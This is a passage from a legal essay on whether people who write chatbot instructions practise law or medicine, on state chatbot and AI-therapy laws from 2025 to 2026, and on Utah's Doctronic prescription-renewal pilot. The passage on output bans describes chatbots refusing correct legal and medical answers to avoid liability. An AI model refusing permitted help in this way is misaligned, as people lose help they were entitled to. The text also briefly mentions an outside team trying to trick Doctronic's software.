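Read literally, this policy would rule out most live legal chatbots for the public. A housing charity could hire a lawyer to check its system prompt, but if the lawyer had to approve each answer before the tenant saw it, the chatbot could no longer reply immediately. A tenant can ask Anthropic's own app the same question and get an immediate answer from the same model. Anthropic's policy is therefore stricter for a charity that writes careful housing instructions than for Anthropic's own general service.

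An AI company's terms of use have less effect on someone who only posts a file. A volunteer who writes eviction instructions may have no account with the company whose chatbot the tenant chooses, and so may never have agreed to its terms. The tenant has agreed to them, but is not obviously giving advice to anyone by asking about their own case.

A state cannot prosecute someone for breaking a developer's terms of use, because these are private contracts that the developer enforces by closing accounts. The terms could still be used as evidence. A builder who ignored them would find it hard to convince a judge that they did not know a licence was needed, and the developer could say that it had forbidden what the builder did. That defence would be weaker if the developer knew about the assistant and left it running.

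### Five questions for an instruction-writer

Courts have not yet decided whether a person who writes instructions for an AI system is practising a profession. Their decisions about books, newsletters, software and emails suggest five questions.

1. Does a person or a machine read the text? In Eric Corley's case, judges gave computer code less protection than a recipe because a computer can carry it out without anyone understanding it.
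2. Does the writer know the client's facts? Norman Dacey could sell his forms in New York, where he had never met his readers, but not tailor them to customers in Connecticut.
3. Who hosts the exchange? A publisher has no further part in a book after selling it, while Frankfort ran the website that chose its customers' bankruptcy exemptions.
4. Does anyone claim a licence or use a professional title? This can break a title restriction even if nobody gives any advice.
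5. Does the user's own judgment come before the act? Anthony Vartuli's trading signals lost their protection because he had told customers to follow them without thinking.

No precedent establishes how much weight each question carries. The table below applies the questions to the five ways of helping a tenant who faces eviction. The last column contains predictions, not court holdings.

| | Who reads the text? | Does the writer know the tenant's facts? | Who hosts the exchange? | Licence or title claimed? | Does the tenant judge before filing? | Likely result for the writer |
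|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Printed guide | The tenant | No | Nobody | No | Yes, at every step | Publishing |
| (b) Form software | A computer | No, but the company's website collects them | The software company | Depends on the advertising | Only if the tenant checks the finished form | Practice in some states, lawful in others |
| (c) General chatbot | A model, which has no instructions about eviction | No, but the developer's computers receive them | The developer | Not unless the chatbot invents one | Usually, when reading the answer | No separate writer; the developer's position is unsettled |
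| (d) Posted instruction file | A model, and the tenant if they open the file | No | The company whose chatbot the tenant chose | No | Yes, in choosing the file and reading the draft | Probably publishing |
| (e) "Tenant Lawyer" | A model; tenants normally cannot see the instructions | No, but the builder's service collects them | The builder | Yes, in the name | Only if the tenant checks the draft | Probably practice, and probably a breach of a title restriction |

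**The printed guide** is the easy case, because its author never hears from the tenant.

States treat form software differently. Texas and North Carolina allow it on conditions, while under the Maryland ruling on Upsolve some features of such software would probably count as legal advice.

Only the developer writes the general chatbot's instructions, and the same rules apply to every subject. Nippon's lawsuit may show whether a developer practises law when its chatbot answers legal questions. Pennsylvania's theory would add a second ground for finding that it does if the chatbot told the tenant that it had passed the bar.

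The volunteer's file resembles the printed guide except that a machine reads it. The volunteer does not learn the tenant's facts, run the chatbot or charge a fee. If the file stated prominently that it is no substitute for a lawyer, Texas's exemption for books, forms and software with such a notice would probably cover it, although the legislature was thinking of programs like Quicken Family Lawyer in 1999. North Carolina is riskier because it wrote its software exemption for registered websites with fixed templates. The volunteer would also be at greater risk if a tenant emailed and the volunteer sent back a version adjusted to that tenant's dates, because that is individualized advice even when written as an instruction to a machine.

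The builder of "Tenant Lawyer" runs the service, receives the tenants' facts and can correct or stop the answers, as LegalZoom could with its questionnaires. The name is a separate problem, because an unlicensed person may not imply that they can provide a lawyer's services. Changing it to "Tenant Helper" would fix that problem but would not settle whether the builder is practising law.

The same text can count as publishing when the volunteer releases it and as practice when the builder uses it in an assistant. The courts treated Dacey's forms in much the same way. The distinction is also practical, because a state that wants to stop wrong advice can order the builder to fix or close the assistant, whereas an order against the volunteer would not change the copies that tenants had already downloaded.

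The result is less clear if the builder makes "Tenant Lawyer" as a custom GPT. The builder chooses the name and the instructions, but OpenAI runs the assistant and holds the information tenants provide. Pennsylvania had a similar choice between the member who created the character Emilie and Character Technologies, and it pursued the company. States will probably do the same where a platform exists, because one injunction against a platform can cover millions of characters, whose creators may be anonymous, abroad or under age.

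### Whether planned advice is individualized

Suppose the volunteer's file instructs the model to ask for the date of the notice, count the days, and direct the tenant to tick the defence box if there are too few. The volunteer doesn't know the tenants but has arranged for each of them to get advice that fits their own dates. A prosecutor could argue that the file exists to produce individualized advice and that its writer only left a machine to collect the facts. Judge Laughrey's comparison between LegalZoom's programmer and a lawyer with a client supports this view. So does the Maryland ruling that a program gives legal advice as soon as it uses a person's facts to narrow their options.

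The volunteer can reply that a printed guide does the same. An author can tell readers to turn to page 12 if they had less than ten days' notice and to page 15 if they had more, and can explain on page 12 which box to tick. Readers with different dates will get different advice, and the author has planned both outcomes. Under the rulings that allowed Dacey's book and the divorce kits, this guide is almost certainly lawful. Foreseeing readers' different circumstances therefore cannot be enough to make a writer a practitioner.

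The reader of the guide applies the rule and can see the page that does not apply. A tenant using a chatbot may see only the conclusion, and may not notice if the model miscounts. The volunteer can reduce this difference by telling the model to state the rule, show its count and ask the tenant to confirm the dates. The tenant can also open the file and read the rule there, which users of Upsolve's program could not easily do.

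The model can also give advice that the volunteer never wrote. A tenant may mention that the landlord accepted part of the rent after serving the notice, which can cancel the notice in some states. The file does not cover this, but the model may raise the issue, correctly or not, because of its training. No printed guide can do that, and it is hard to call the volunteer the author of the resulting advice. The prosecutor's argument is strongest for advice the volunteer planned and weakens as the model contributes more.

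A rule based on how much of the advice came from the writer would discourage careful instructions. Emilie's creator wrote seven words and left everything else to the model. A court could more easily trace advice to a volunteer who sets out each state's notice period and tests the results. Volunteers could protect themselves by writing vaguer instructions, and tenants would then get more of the model's guesses.

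Even if a court treats the file as something like computer code, a state may have to justify any restriction on it as a restriction on speech. The eviction file has an effect only when the model produces words about the law and a tenant acts on them, whereas Corley's program unlocked discs. An official who objects to the file is therefore objecting to legal advice, and under *Chiles* and the Texas ruling for Ronald Hines, the state would need a better reason than the label "practice". New York could rely on the Second Circuit's more lenient ruling about Upsolve's volunteers, but those volunteers were going to advise debtors one at a time, which the writer of a public file does not do.

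### Whose tool is the chatbot?

The tenant's right to represent themselves does not cover a helper. It did not protect Virginia Cramer, whose customers were all representing themselves when she prepared their divorce papers. A helper therefore still needs to be a publisher or have a licence.

But the right supports the volunteer in another way. A tenant who loads the file is instructing the chatbot, just as if the tenant had typed the instructions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often consult, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under that description, the chatbot with the volunteer's file is the tenant's instrument. "Tenant Lawyer" is harder to classify, because the tenant uses it to get advice and the builder uses it to give it.

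Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that because programs have no intentions, the law should hold the people and companies who design and use them to objective standards of behaviour. This approach fits practice restrictions well, because most of them do not require an intention to practise. It makes the builder of "Tenant Lawyer" answerable for what the assistant foreseeably does. It is less helpful for identifying one responsible person when a volunteer, a tenant and a developer have each supplied part of the conversation.

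### Aiding someone else's practice

A prosecutor who cannot show that the volunteer practised law might accuse the volunteer of helping someone else to do so. New York and North Carolina both prohibit this, but their rules apply only if an unlicensed person is practising. The tenant is acting for themselves, which is lawful, and the chatbot is not a person. That leaves the company that runs the chatbot. The volunteer would be guilty of aiding the company only if it was practising law when its chatbot answered, and no court has held that a company practises law through a general-purpose model's answers.

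The volunteer's state of mind would matter too. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the killer had followed. Written instructions to strangers can therefore count as aiding, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. The volunteer, by contrast, intends tenants to fill in their own court forms. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held, under a federal anti-terrorism law, that offering a generally available service while knowing that some terrorists use it is not enough to count as aiding. State courts need not follow that reading in licensing cases, but the reasoning fits someone who posts a file for everyone.

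A real risk appears if another person runs the file for the tenant, just as the South Carolina man broke the law by using a Quicken program to make someone else's will. If a document-preparation business asks the volunteer for a version to use with paying customers, a volunteer who agrees is aiding an unlicensed person and knows what the business intends to do.

For "Tenant Lawyer", the builder would be practising law and the model's developer might be helping. The developer's terms against unlicensed advice would help to show that it did not intend to assist. They would count for less if it kept supplying the model after tenants or regulators complained. Pennsylvania could have tried this theory against Emilie's creator and Character Technologies, but it would first have had to show that the creator, a member who wrote seven words, was practising medicine.

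### When a lawyer or a doctor writes the instructions

A licence removes the main objection to writing instructions, at least in the state that issued it, but it brings duties that an unlicensed volunteer does not have.

The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted with changes, make lawyers responsible for supervising nonlawyers who work for them. Since 2012 the supervision rule has referred to nonlawyer "assistance" instead of "assistants", so that it covers outside services as well as employees. In a 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, the association told lawyers to check a model's output, with the amount of checking depending on the task. A lawyer can do this when a model drafts a letter for the lawyer to sign. When a lawyer's AI assistant answers tenants directly, the lawyer can test the instructions beforehand and read a sample of conversations afterwards,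 but no lawyer sees an answer before the tenant acts on it. North Carolina's requirement that a lawyer review every template does not solve this, because a model writes a new answer each time.

**Malpractice.** Courts normally let only clients sue a lawyer for careless advice, but a person can become a client without signing anything. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman met a Minnesota lawyer once, paid nothing, and understood him to say that she had no case over her husband's medical treatment. He did not mention the two-year deadline for suing, and she missed it. The state's supreme court upheld a verdict of about $650,000 against the lawyer's firm. A tenant who gives the facts of a case to an assistant on a lawyer's own website, and relies on the answer, could make a similar argument. The lawyer could respond that the site carried a disclaimer and that nobody at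 the firm had read the facts. A lawyer who had promised to take responsibility for the assistant's advice could not use either defense. Someone who only read a file the lawyer had posted would have a much weaker claim, as readers of legal textbooks do.

A licence to practise law or medicine normally covers only the state that issued it. An Ohio lawyer can post a file about Kentucky evictions, just as they can write a book about them. But if the lawyer hosts an assistant that advises Kentucky tenants about Kentucky law, Kentucky may regard this as practice without a Kentucky licence. Doctors usually need a licence in the state where the patient is. An assistant can ask users where they are and turn away those in other states, as Upsolve turned away people whose cases its program could not handle. But users can give the wrong state, and a downloaded file works in any state.

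## Laws aimed at what chatbots may say, 2025 to 2026

Pennsylvania's case over the character Emilie relied on a law written for human doctors and people posing as doctors. Since 2025, legislatures have also written rules specifically for chatbots. A title rule bars a chatbot or its advertising from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. A ban on offering bars a company from providing a service, such as therapy, unless a human professional delivers it. A ban on outputs prohibits certain answers, regardless of how the company advertises the chatbot. A duty to disclose allows the chatbot to answer but requires a notice. Most of the new laws concern mental health, but the most widely used chatbots each use one model to discuss every subject.

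### New York's S7263 as introduced

In April 2025 Senator Kristen Gonzalez proposed restricting what chatbots could say in law and more than a dozen other professions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), known as S7263, would bar a chatbot's owner or operator from permitting it to give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlawful if a natural person gave it. The bill referred to the state's existing offences of practising without a licence and using a reserved title. It covered doctors, nurses, pharmacists, vets, engineers, architects, psychologists and social workers, among others, but not accountants.

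Because of the comparison with a natural person, a judge would only have had to ask whether a human who gave the same answer would have broken the law, not whether software is a "person" or can practise a profession. The comparison also carried over the old limits on licensing. A New Yorker may publish a general guide to eviction, as Norman Dacey published his forms, so a chatbot could have explained the notice rule to anyone, but it could not have counted a particular tenant's days and told them which box to tick. The first Assembly draft, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), had no such limit for health. It would have barred "any medical or psychological advice", including general advice that a newspaper may print.

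S7263 put the duty on the "proprietor", meaning any person, business, organization or government body that "owns, operates or deploys" a chatbot. It excluded outside developers that license their technology to a proprietor. OpenAI would have been responsible for ChatGPT, which it runs itself. If a housing charity put OpenAI's model on its own website, the charity, not OpenAI, would have been responsible, even though the charity cannot retrain the model. The builder of "Tenant Lawyer" would also have been a proprietor. The bill probably would not have covered the volunteer who posts an eviction file, because the volunteer runs no chatbot. The law firm Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* pointed out that several companies might count as proprietors of the same chatbot. A custom GPT would raise this problem, because its builder offers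 it and OpenAI operates it.

The bill would have let anyone who suffered a loss, including people who had not used the chatbot, sue for "actual damages", plus attorneys' fees if the violation was wilful. Nippon Life, which paid lawyers to answer filings that it says ChatGPT drafted, could have argued that its legal costs were damages. A tenant who won a case with a chatbot's help would have had no loss to sue over. Private suits would therefore have punished harmful advice much more often than good advice, even though the ban covered both.

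The New York bill required proprietors to tell users that they were talking to a machine, in type no smaller than the largest on the website, but that notice alone did not protect them from liability. Texas had taken the opposite approach to legal software in 1999, when it made a conspicuous notice enough to avoid liability. Because the New York clause covered only the notice that the chatbot is not human, a proprietor could still have argued that a different warning, such as "this is general information, not advice on your case", affected whether the answer counted as professional practice.

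In January 2026 the New York State Bar Association's committee on AI supported the bill in a *Memorandum in Support* (2026), though not on behalf of the whole association. The committee had "significant concerns" about covering so many professions together, because companies would not know how to comply and might drop legitimate uses. It recommended starting with the areas where New Yorkers' health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake, and noted that Nevada, Utah and Illinois had begun with mental health.

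Perkins Coie expected companies to filter or abandon legal and health uses, since the bill did not define "substantive". In *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, Yolin (2026), a health lawyer, thought the bill might increase lawsuits more than it reduced unlicensed practice. An opponent quoted in Feedbagel's *New York Bill Would Hold Chatbot Operators Liable for AI Advice* warned that it would affect government and nonprofit chatbots that explain tenants' rights. The warning overstates what the text prohibited, because a human may lawfully explain those rights in general terms. But tenants usually ask about their own case, and a charity that could not stop its chatbot from answering such questions would have had good reason to shut the chatbot down.

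Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, said that users could still get general information and advice if the chatbot did not present it as coming from a licensed professional. This was inaccurate at the time because the bill applied New York's restrictions on practicing a licensed profession to chatbots, as well as its restrictions on using professional titles. A diagnosis could therefore have violated the bill even if the chatbot never claimed to be a doctor.

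### The amended bill

On 26 May 2026 the sponsors rewrote S7263 to match Gonzalez's description. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, an operator may not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner" in a way that would be unlawful for a natural person. The amendment removed the ban on substantive answers and the private right to sue, but kept the exclusion for developers and the rule that a notice is no defence. The attorney general would enforce the law and could seek up to $15,000 a day. Operators would not be liable if a user deliberately got around their terms or safeguards to produce the impersonation.

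The amended bill replaces a ban on outputs with a rule about professional titles. A chatbot that counts a tenant's days would no longer violate it, but one that calls itself a lawyer while doing so might. Proving that an operator acted "knowingly" could be difficult. Every operator is deemed to know that chatbots cannot lawfully practise a profession, but not what each chatbot tells its users. A company would be much easier to pursue if it had received a complaint about a character like Emilie and left it running.

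According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the Senate sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, four days after its companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), became eligible for a vote. LegiScan lists no later action. The two-year session ends with 2026, so if the bill does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

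Similar bills elsewhere have not become law either. Virginia legislators tabled in committee a bill that would have covered many professions and allowed private suits, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026). A New Hampshire bill on AI in any licensed profession, which would not allow private suits, was still pending in May.

### Laws on therapy and health titles

Legislatures have had more success with laws on single fields. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists seven states with restrictions on therapy chatbots: Illinois and Nevada from 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont from 2026. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists six, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. California's AB 489 covers all the health professions but restricts only the use of their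 titles.

The table gives the main rule in each law. Words in quotation marks are from the text of the law or bill.

| Law | Main rule | Whom it binds | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | No AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care from a person, and no claim that a system can provide it | AI providers | Ban on offering, and title rule |
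| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | Nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Individuals and companies | Ban on offering |
| California AB 489 (2025) | No words implying that advice comes from "a natural person" with a health licence | Anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system | Title rule |
| Tennessee SB 1580 (2026) | No claim that a system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" | Anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system | Title rule |
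| Maine LD 2082 (2026) | No therapy offered to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it | Any person | Ban on offering |
| Colorado HB 26-1195 (2026) | No words implying that an AI system's output is "equivalent to" a licensed therapist's services | Any person | Title rule |
| Vermont Act 156 (2026) | No mental health services unless "provided by a mental health professional" | A "corporation or entity" | Ban on offering |
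| Rhode Island S 2197 (2026) | No therapy offered to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it | Individuals and companies | Ban on offering |
| New York S7263 as introduced (not enacted) | No "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlawful from a person | Proprietors, but not developers that only license technology | Ban on outputs |
| New York S7263 as amended (not enacted) | No impersonation of a licensed professional | Operators, with the same exclusion | Title rule |

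Several of these laws also limit how licensed therapists may use AI. Illinois therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026) allows AI to take part in therapeutic conversation only while the therapist is also taking part, and requires a therapist to approve any AI-generated treatment plan.

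The laws also differ in who can enforce them. Illinois leaves enforcement to its licensing department, which can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation. Tennessee lets private people sue, according to LexBlog (2026). Vermont treats a violation as a breach of its consumer protection law, so both the attorney general and private parties can sue. Maine treats a violation as an unfair trade practice.

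### Title rules

A company with one model for all subjects can follow a title rule without dropping any of them. It can train the model to deny that it holds a licence and test it with questions like those the Pennsylvania investigator put to Emilie. It can also stop users from naming a character "Dr". The company does not need to know eviction law or the user's medical history to spot a violation, because the forbidden claim appears in the text. Mistakes could still be expensive, because California counts each use of a prohibited phrase as a separate violation. A model that wrongly called itself a nurse in a thousand conversations could produce a thousand violations.

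A title rule can block harmless uses, such as a medical student practising with a simulated senior doctor or a novelist asking for a psychiatrist's side of a conversation. Colorado exempts simulations only in accredited or approved training programmes. S7263 handles fiction better because it compares a chatbot with a natural person, which gives the chatbot the same freedom as an actor.

The Colorado and Tennessee rules could also suppress true statements. Suppose a careful trial found that a chatbot relieved depression as well as licensed therapists did. The company could not advertise in Colorado that the chatbot's output was equivalent to a therapist's, and in Tennessee it would risk a lawsuit by telling the public that the chatbot could do a therapist's job. The FTC took a narrower approach with DoNotPay, which may claim to substitute for a professional if it has evidence to support the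 claim.

Title rules are the easiest of the four kinds to defend in court, because the First Amendment does not protect a business that misleads customers about its credentials. It does protect truthful advertising, and a state that restricts such advertising must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. A judge could therefore uphold most of Colorado's rule and still strike down its ban on claims of equivalence. John Rosemond's victory over Kentucky only partly helps a chatbot company, because he held a psychology licence in another state.

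### Bans on offering a service

Illinois was the first state to ban AI therapy outright, according to Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists*. The ban is easy to apply to an app advertised as an AI therapist, but harder to apply to a general chatbot not marketed for therapy. The law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. A chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise to a user who describes panic attacks may well improve that user's mental health, so an official could argue that the company has provided therapy even though it never advertised or offered it.

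In Maine, the bill sponsor's announcement, *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used* (Maine House Democrats), gave ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot that could not replace a therapist. The legislature later amended the bill, so the announcement does not settle whether the final law applies to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" more clearly excludes general chatbots. A general-purpose model is not specifically programmed for therapy, but one whose system prompt sets out a course of cognitive behavioural therapy probably is. The person who writes the instructions could therefore turn a lawful general model into an unlawful service. Perversely, a psychologist who builds a carefully tested therapy assistant takes more legal risk than a company whose general model produces the same conversation without such instructions.

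The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines therapeutic communication very broadly, with examples that include "reassurance or empathy in response to emotional or psychological distress". But the communication must be intended to diagnose, treat or support recovery. The definition of mental health services also refers to therapeutic decisions, meaning final clinical decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot that comforts a lonely user probably falls outside that definition. The ban binds only a "corporation or entity", so it seems not to cover an individual volunteer who hosts a chatbot.

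Rhode Island's law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, according to the law firm Orrick. An instruction file for managing anxiety resembles a self-help book, but a hosted chatbot that takes a user through the same steps resembles a counsellor. The law took effect on 22 June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). Becker's gives 1 January 2027, which is when the state's separate law on AI companions takes effect.

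Colorado's law restricts what licensed and other lawful therapists do with AI, and what anyone claims about it. That is narrower than its supporters suggested. One sponsor, quoted by Capitol Releases, described the law as "prohibiting the use of AI to independently provide therapy to a patient", and Becker's also calls it a ban on therapy chatbots. A company can still let its general chatbot talk to a depressed user in Colorado if it makes none of the forbidden claims. The law also exempts journaling, coaching, mood tracking and similar tools that do not diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly state that they are no substitute for clinical care.

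A company can reduce its risk under a ban on offering therapy by removing therapy from its marketing and instructing the model to recommend a human therapist. Blocking all talk of mental health would be safer for the company but worse for many users. These bans are likely to remove purpose-built products first, even good ones. An Illinois therapist cannot let a chatbot practise therapeutic exercises with a client between sessions, but the client can ask a general chatbot for the same exercises.

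A state can argue that a ban on offering AI therapy regulates a business rather than an opinion. The Eleventh Circuit accepted a similar argument against Heather Del Castillo, the Florida diet coach. But the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles* makes it harder to call talk therapy conduct, and a judge in Texas or Indiana would probably require evidence that AI therapy harms people. The bans take no side on what a therapist should recommend, so they raise the question about viewpoint-neutral laws that Justice Kagan left open in *Chiles*.

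Vermont would also have trouble arguing that it is protecting patients from unqualified people, because it allows services from rostered psychotherapists who hold no licence and from "any other professional who provides mental health services". It would have to prove that a human without a licence is safer than a machine.

California may also adopt a ban of this type. A bill by Senator Steve Padilla, reported in September 2026, would let AI assist clinicians and do administrative work but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*).

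### Bans on outputs

The original S7263 would have required a company to decide, for every chatbot answer, whether a human who said the same thing would be practising one of the listed professions without a licence. Lawyers and judges have disagreed since the 1930s about where that line falls. A chatbot could state how many days' notice a landlord must give, but if the tenant then gave the dates, any useful reply would apply the rule to those dates.

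A company with a general-purpose chatbot could have refused legal and medical questions from New York, kept its answers general, or hired professionals to review each answer before the user saw it, though such review is impractical for a live chatbot. Because the company could have been sued over a bad answer but would have faced no penalty for refusing to help, it would have had a reason to block correct answers along with wrong ones. A pet owner might have lost a warning that a dog needed urgent care, and a patient might have lost an explanation of their laboratory result. People who can easily afford a professional would have lost the least.

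The free speech case against a ban on outputs is stronger than the case against the other kinds, because the state objects to the words themselves. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, from NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argues that *Chiles* "answers" attempts to give AI-generated content less protection. That goes too far, because the Supreme Court was considering a human counsellor and a law that favored one viewpoint, and no appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's answer is speech. New York could also have relied on the Second Circuit's ruling in Upsolve's case, which treats the state's rule against unlicensed legal advice as content-neutral. The original bill improved on ordinary unauthorized-practice laws by requiring a private plaintiff to prove actual damages, though unlike a malpractice plaintiff, that person would not have had to show that anyone was careless.

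On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on certain chatbot outputs for children, which takes effect on 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law lists twelve categories of unsafe features that companies may not offer to minors or to users whose age they have not checked (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

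This law's definition shows how a rule for "companions" can cover a general assistant, though it is mostly not about licensed advice. The law applies to generative AI with a conversational interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Chatbots offered only for customer service, or only for research or technical help, are exempt if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A general model can respond on almost any topic, so it does not qualify. Its operator must check users' ages or remove the listed features for everyone whose age it does not know.

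Technology companies know that these definitions matter. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that companies were trying to write state safety rules that exempted some of their key products.

### Duties to disclose

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to tell users that they are AI and not human. A Maine law of the same year covers any chatbot used in trade that might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is a person, according to the Maine Legislature's *Enacted Law Summaries* (2025). In April 2026, Nebraska required chatbots to disclose that they are AI and barred them from claiming to be designed for professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

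Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Shared themes include notices about AI and bans on misrepresenting licensed services. Nine of the twelve laws take effect in 2027.

A company with a general-purpose chatbot can easily comply with a disclosure rule by showing every user the same notice, which neither blocks nor corrects any answer. Graciela Dela Torre appears to have known that ChatGPT was software when she asked it to judge her lawyer's advice, so she would have learned nothing new from a notice that it was AI. A warning that a chatbot's answers may be wrong is more relevant, and New York's legislature voted almost unanimously in 2026 to require one.

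Hochul vetoed that bill on 20 November. It would have required every generative AI system to show a clear notice on its interface that its output "may be inaccurate" (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Hochul objected that the rule would apply to artistic and expressive content not meant to be factual, which might violate the First Amendment. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill. ChatGPT already showed such a warning, while Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had one only in its terms of service.

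Her objection has some merit for a program that writes poems or generates film scenes, where "may be inaccurate" means little, but it is weaker for a chatbot that answers medical questions. States may require sellers to disclose uncontroversial facts, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Chiles*, and hardly anyone disputes that AI systems make mistakes. But courts developed that rule for advertising and the terms of a sale, and a notice displayed beside everything a program writes goes beyond both.

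A narrower bill could require the warning only when a chatbot gives legal, medical or financial answers. It would meet Hochul's stated objection, but a company with one model would have to detect the subject of each conversation. Showing everyone the warning would be simpler, and a company could do that voluntarily. Clyde Vanel, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, told Campbell that he hoped to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027.

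### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could make much of this state legislation unenforceable. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list them. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

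Because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. The order also directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful outputs. That argument would most threaten a ban like the original S7263, which would have suppressed correct legal answers as well as wrong ones. It would do little against a rule that stops a chatbot from inventing a licence number, because an invented number is false.

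The order called for a bill that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. New York's law on minors would probably fit that exception, but the therapy laws, which mostly protect adults, would not. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. Illinois could answer that unlicensed therapy is already unlawful when a human provides it. Vermont could not make that argument as easily, because its law allows some therapists to practise without a licence.

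Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026, and states kept legislating despite Trump's warnings. If Congress does override them, the old licensing statutes may be more likely to survive than the new chatbot laws. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, for example, does not mention AI. It applies to everyone who claims to be a doctor, so Congress would need a much broader override to displace it than to displace a law written only for machines.

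## Licensing the system itself, and the evidence on competence and harm

A state can instead let an AI system do licensed work under conditions. Since January 2026, Utah has allowed software from the company Doctronic to renew some prescriptions, a job that state and federal law reserve for licensed people.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's AI office can suspend state enforcement of a law for a company that wants to test an AI product, in return for data. According to National Law Review, the office's earlier partners were ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps to diagnose dental conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, both sides signed it in October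 2025.

For twelve months, with one possible extension, the state's licensing division would not act against Doctronic's software for unlicensed practice when the software renewed a prescription. The division also would not discipline a doctor whose name appeared on a renewal but who had never dealt with the patient. Patients could still sue Doctronic, and the company agreed to cover claims against the state agencies.

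A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the order to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. The software may not start a new drug or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injections.

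Utah is testing the software through supervised practice instead of an examination, rather like a junior doctor's training. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company will check only 10% of cases.

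Fierce Healthcare also reported results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The software referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. These figures are limited because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and the 97% figure counts cases that only one of the two doctors approved.

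According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. But a doctor had checked every renewal first, so the record does not show what the software would have done alone. The sample was also small, so even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase came to serious harm, the true rate of such harm could be as high as about 1 in 80. An outside team that tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and has since started an independent evaluation.

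### Who answers for a bad renewal

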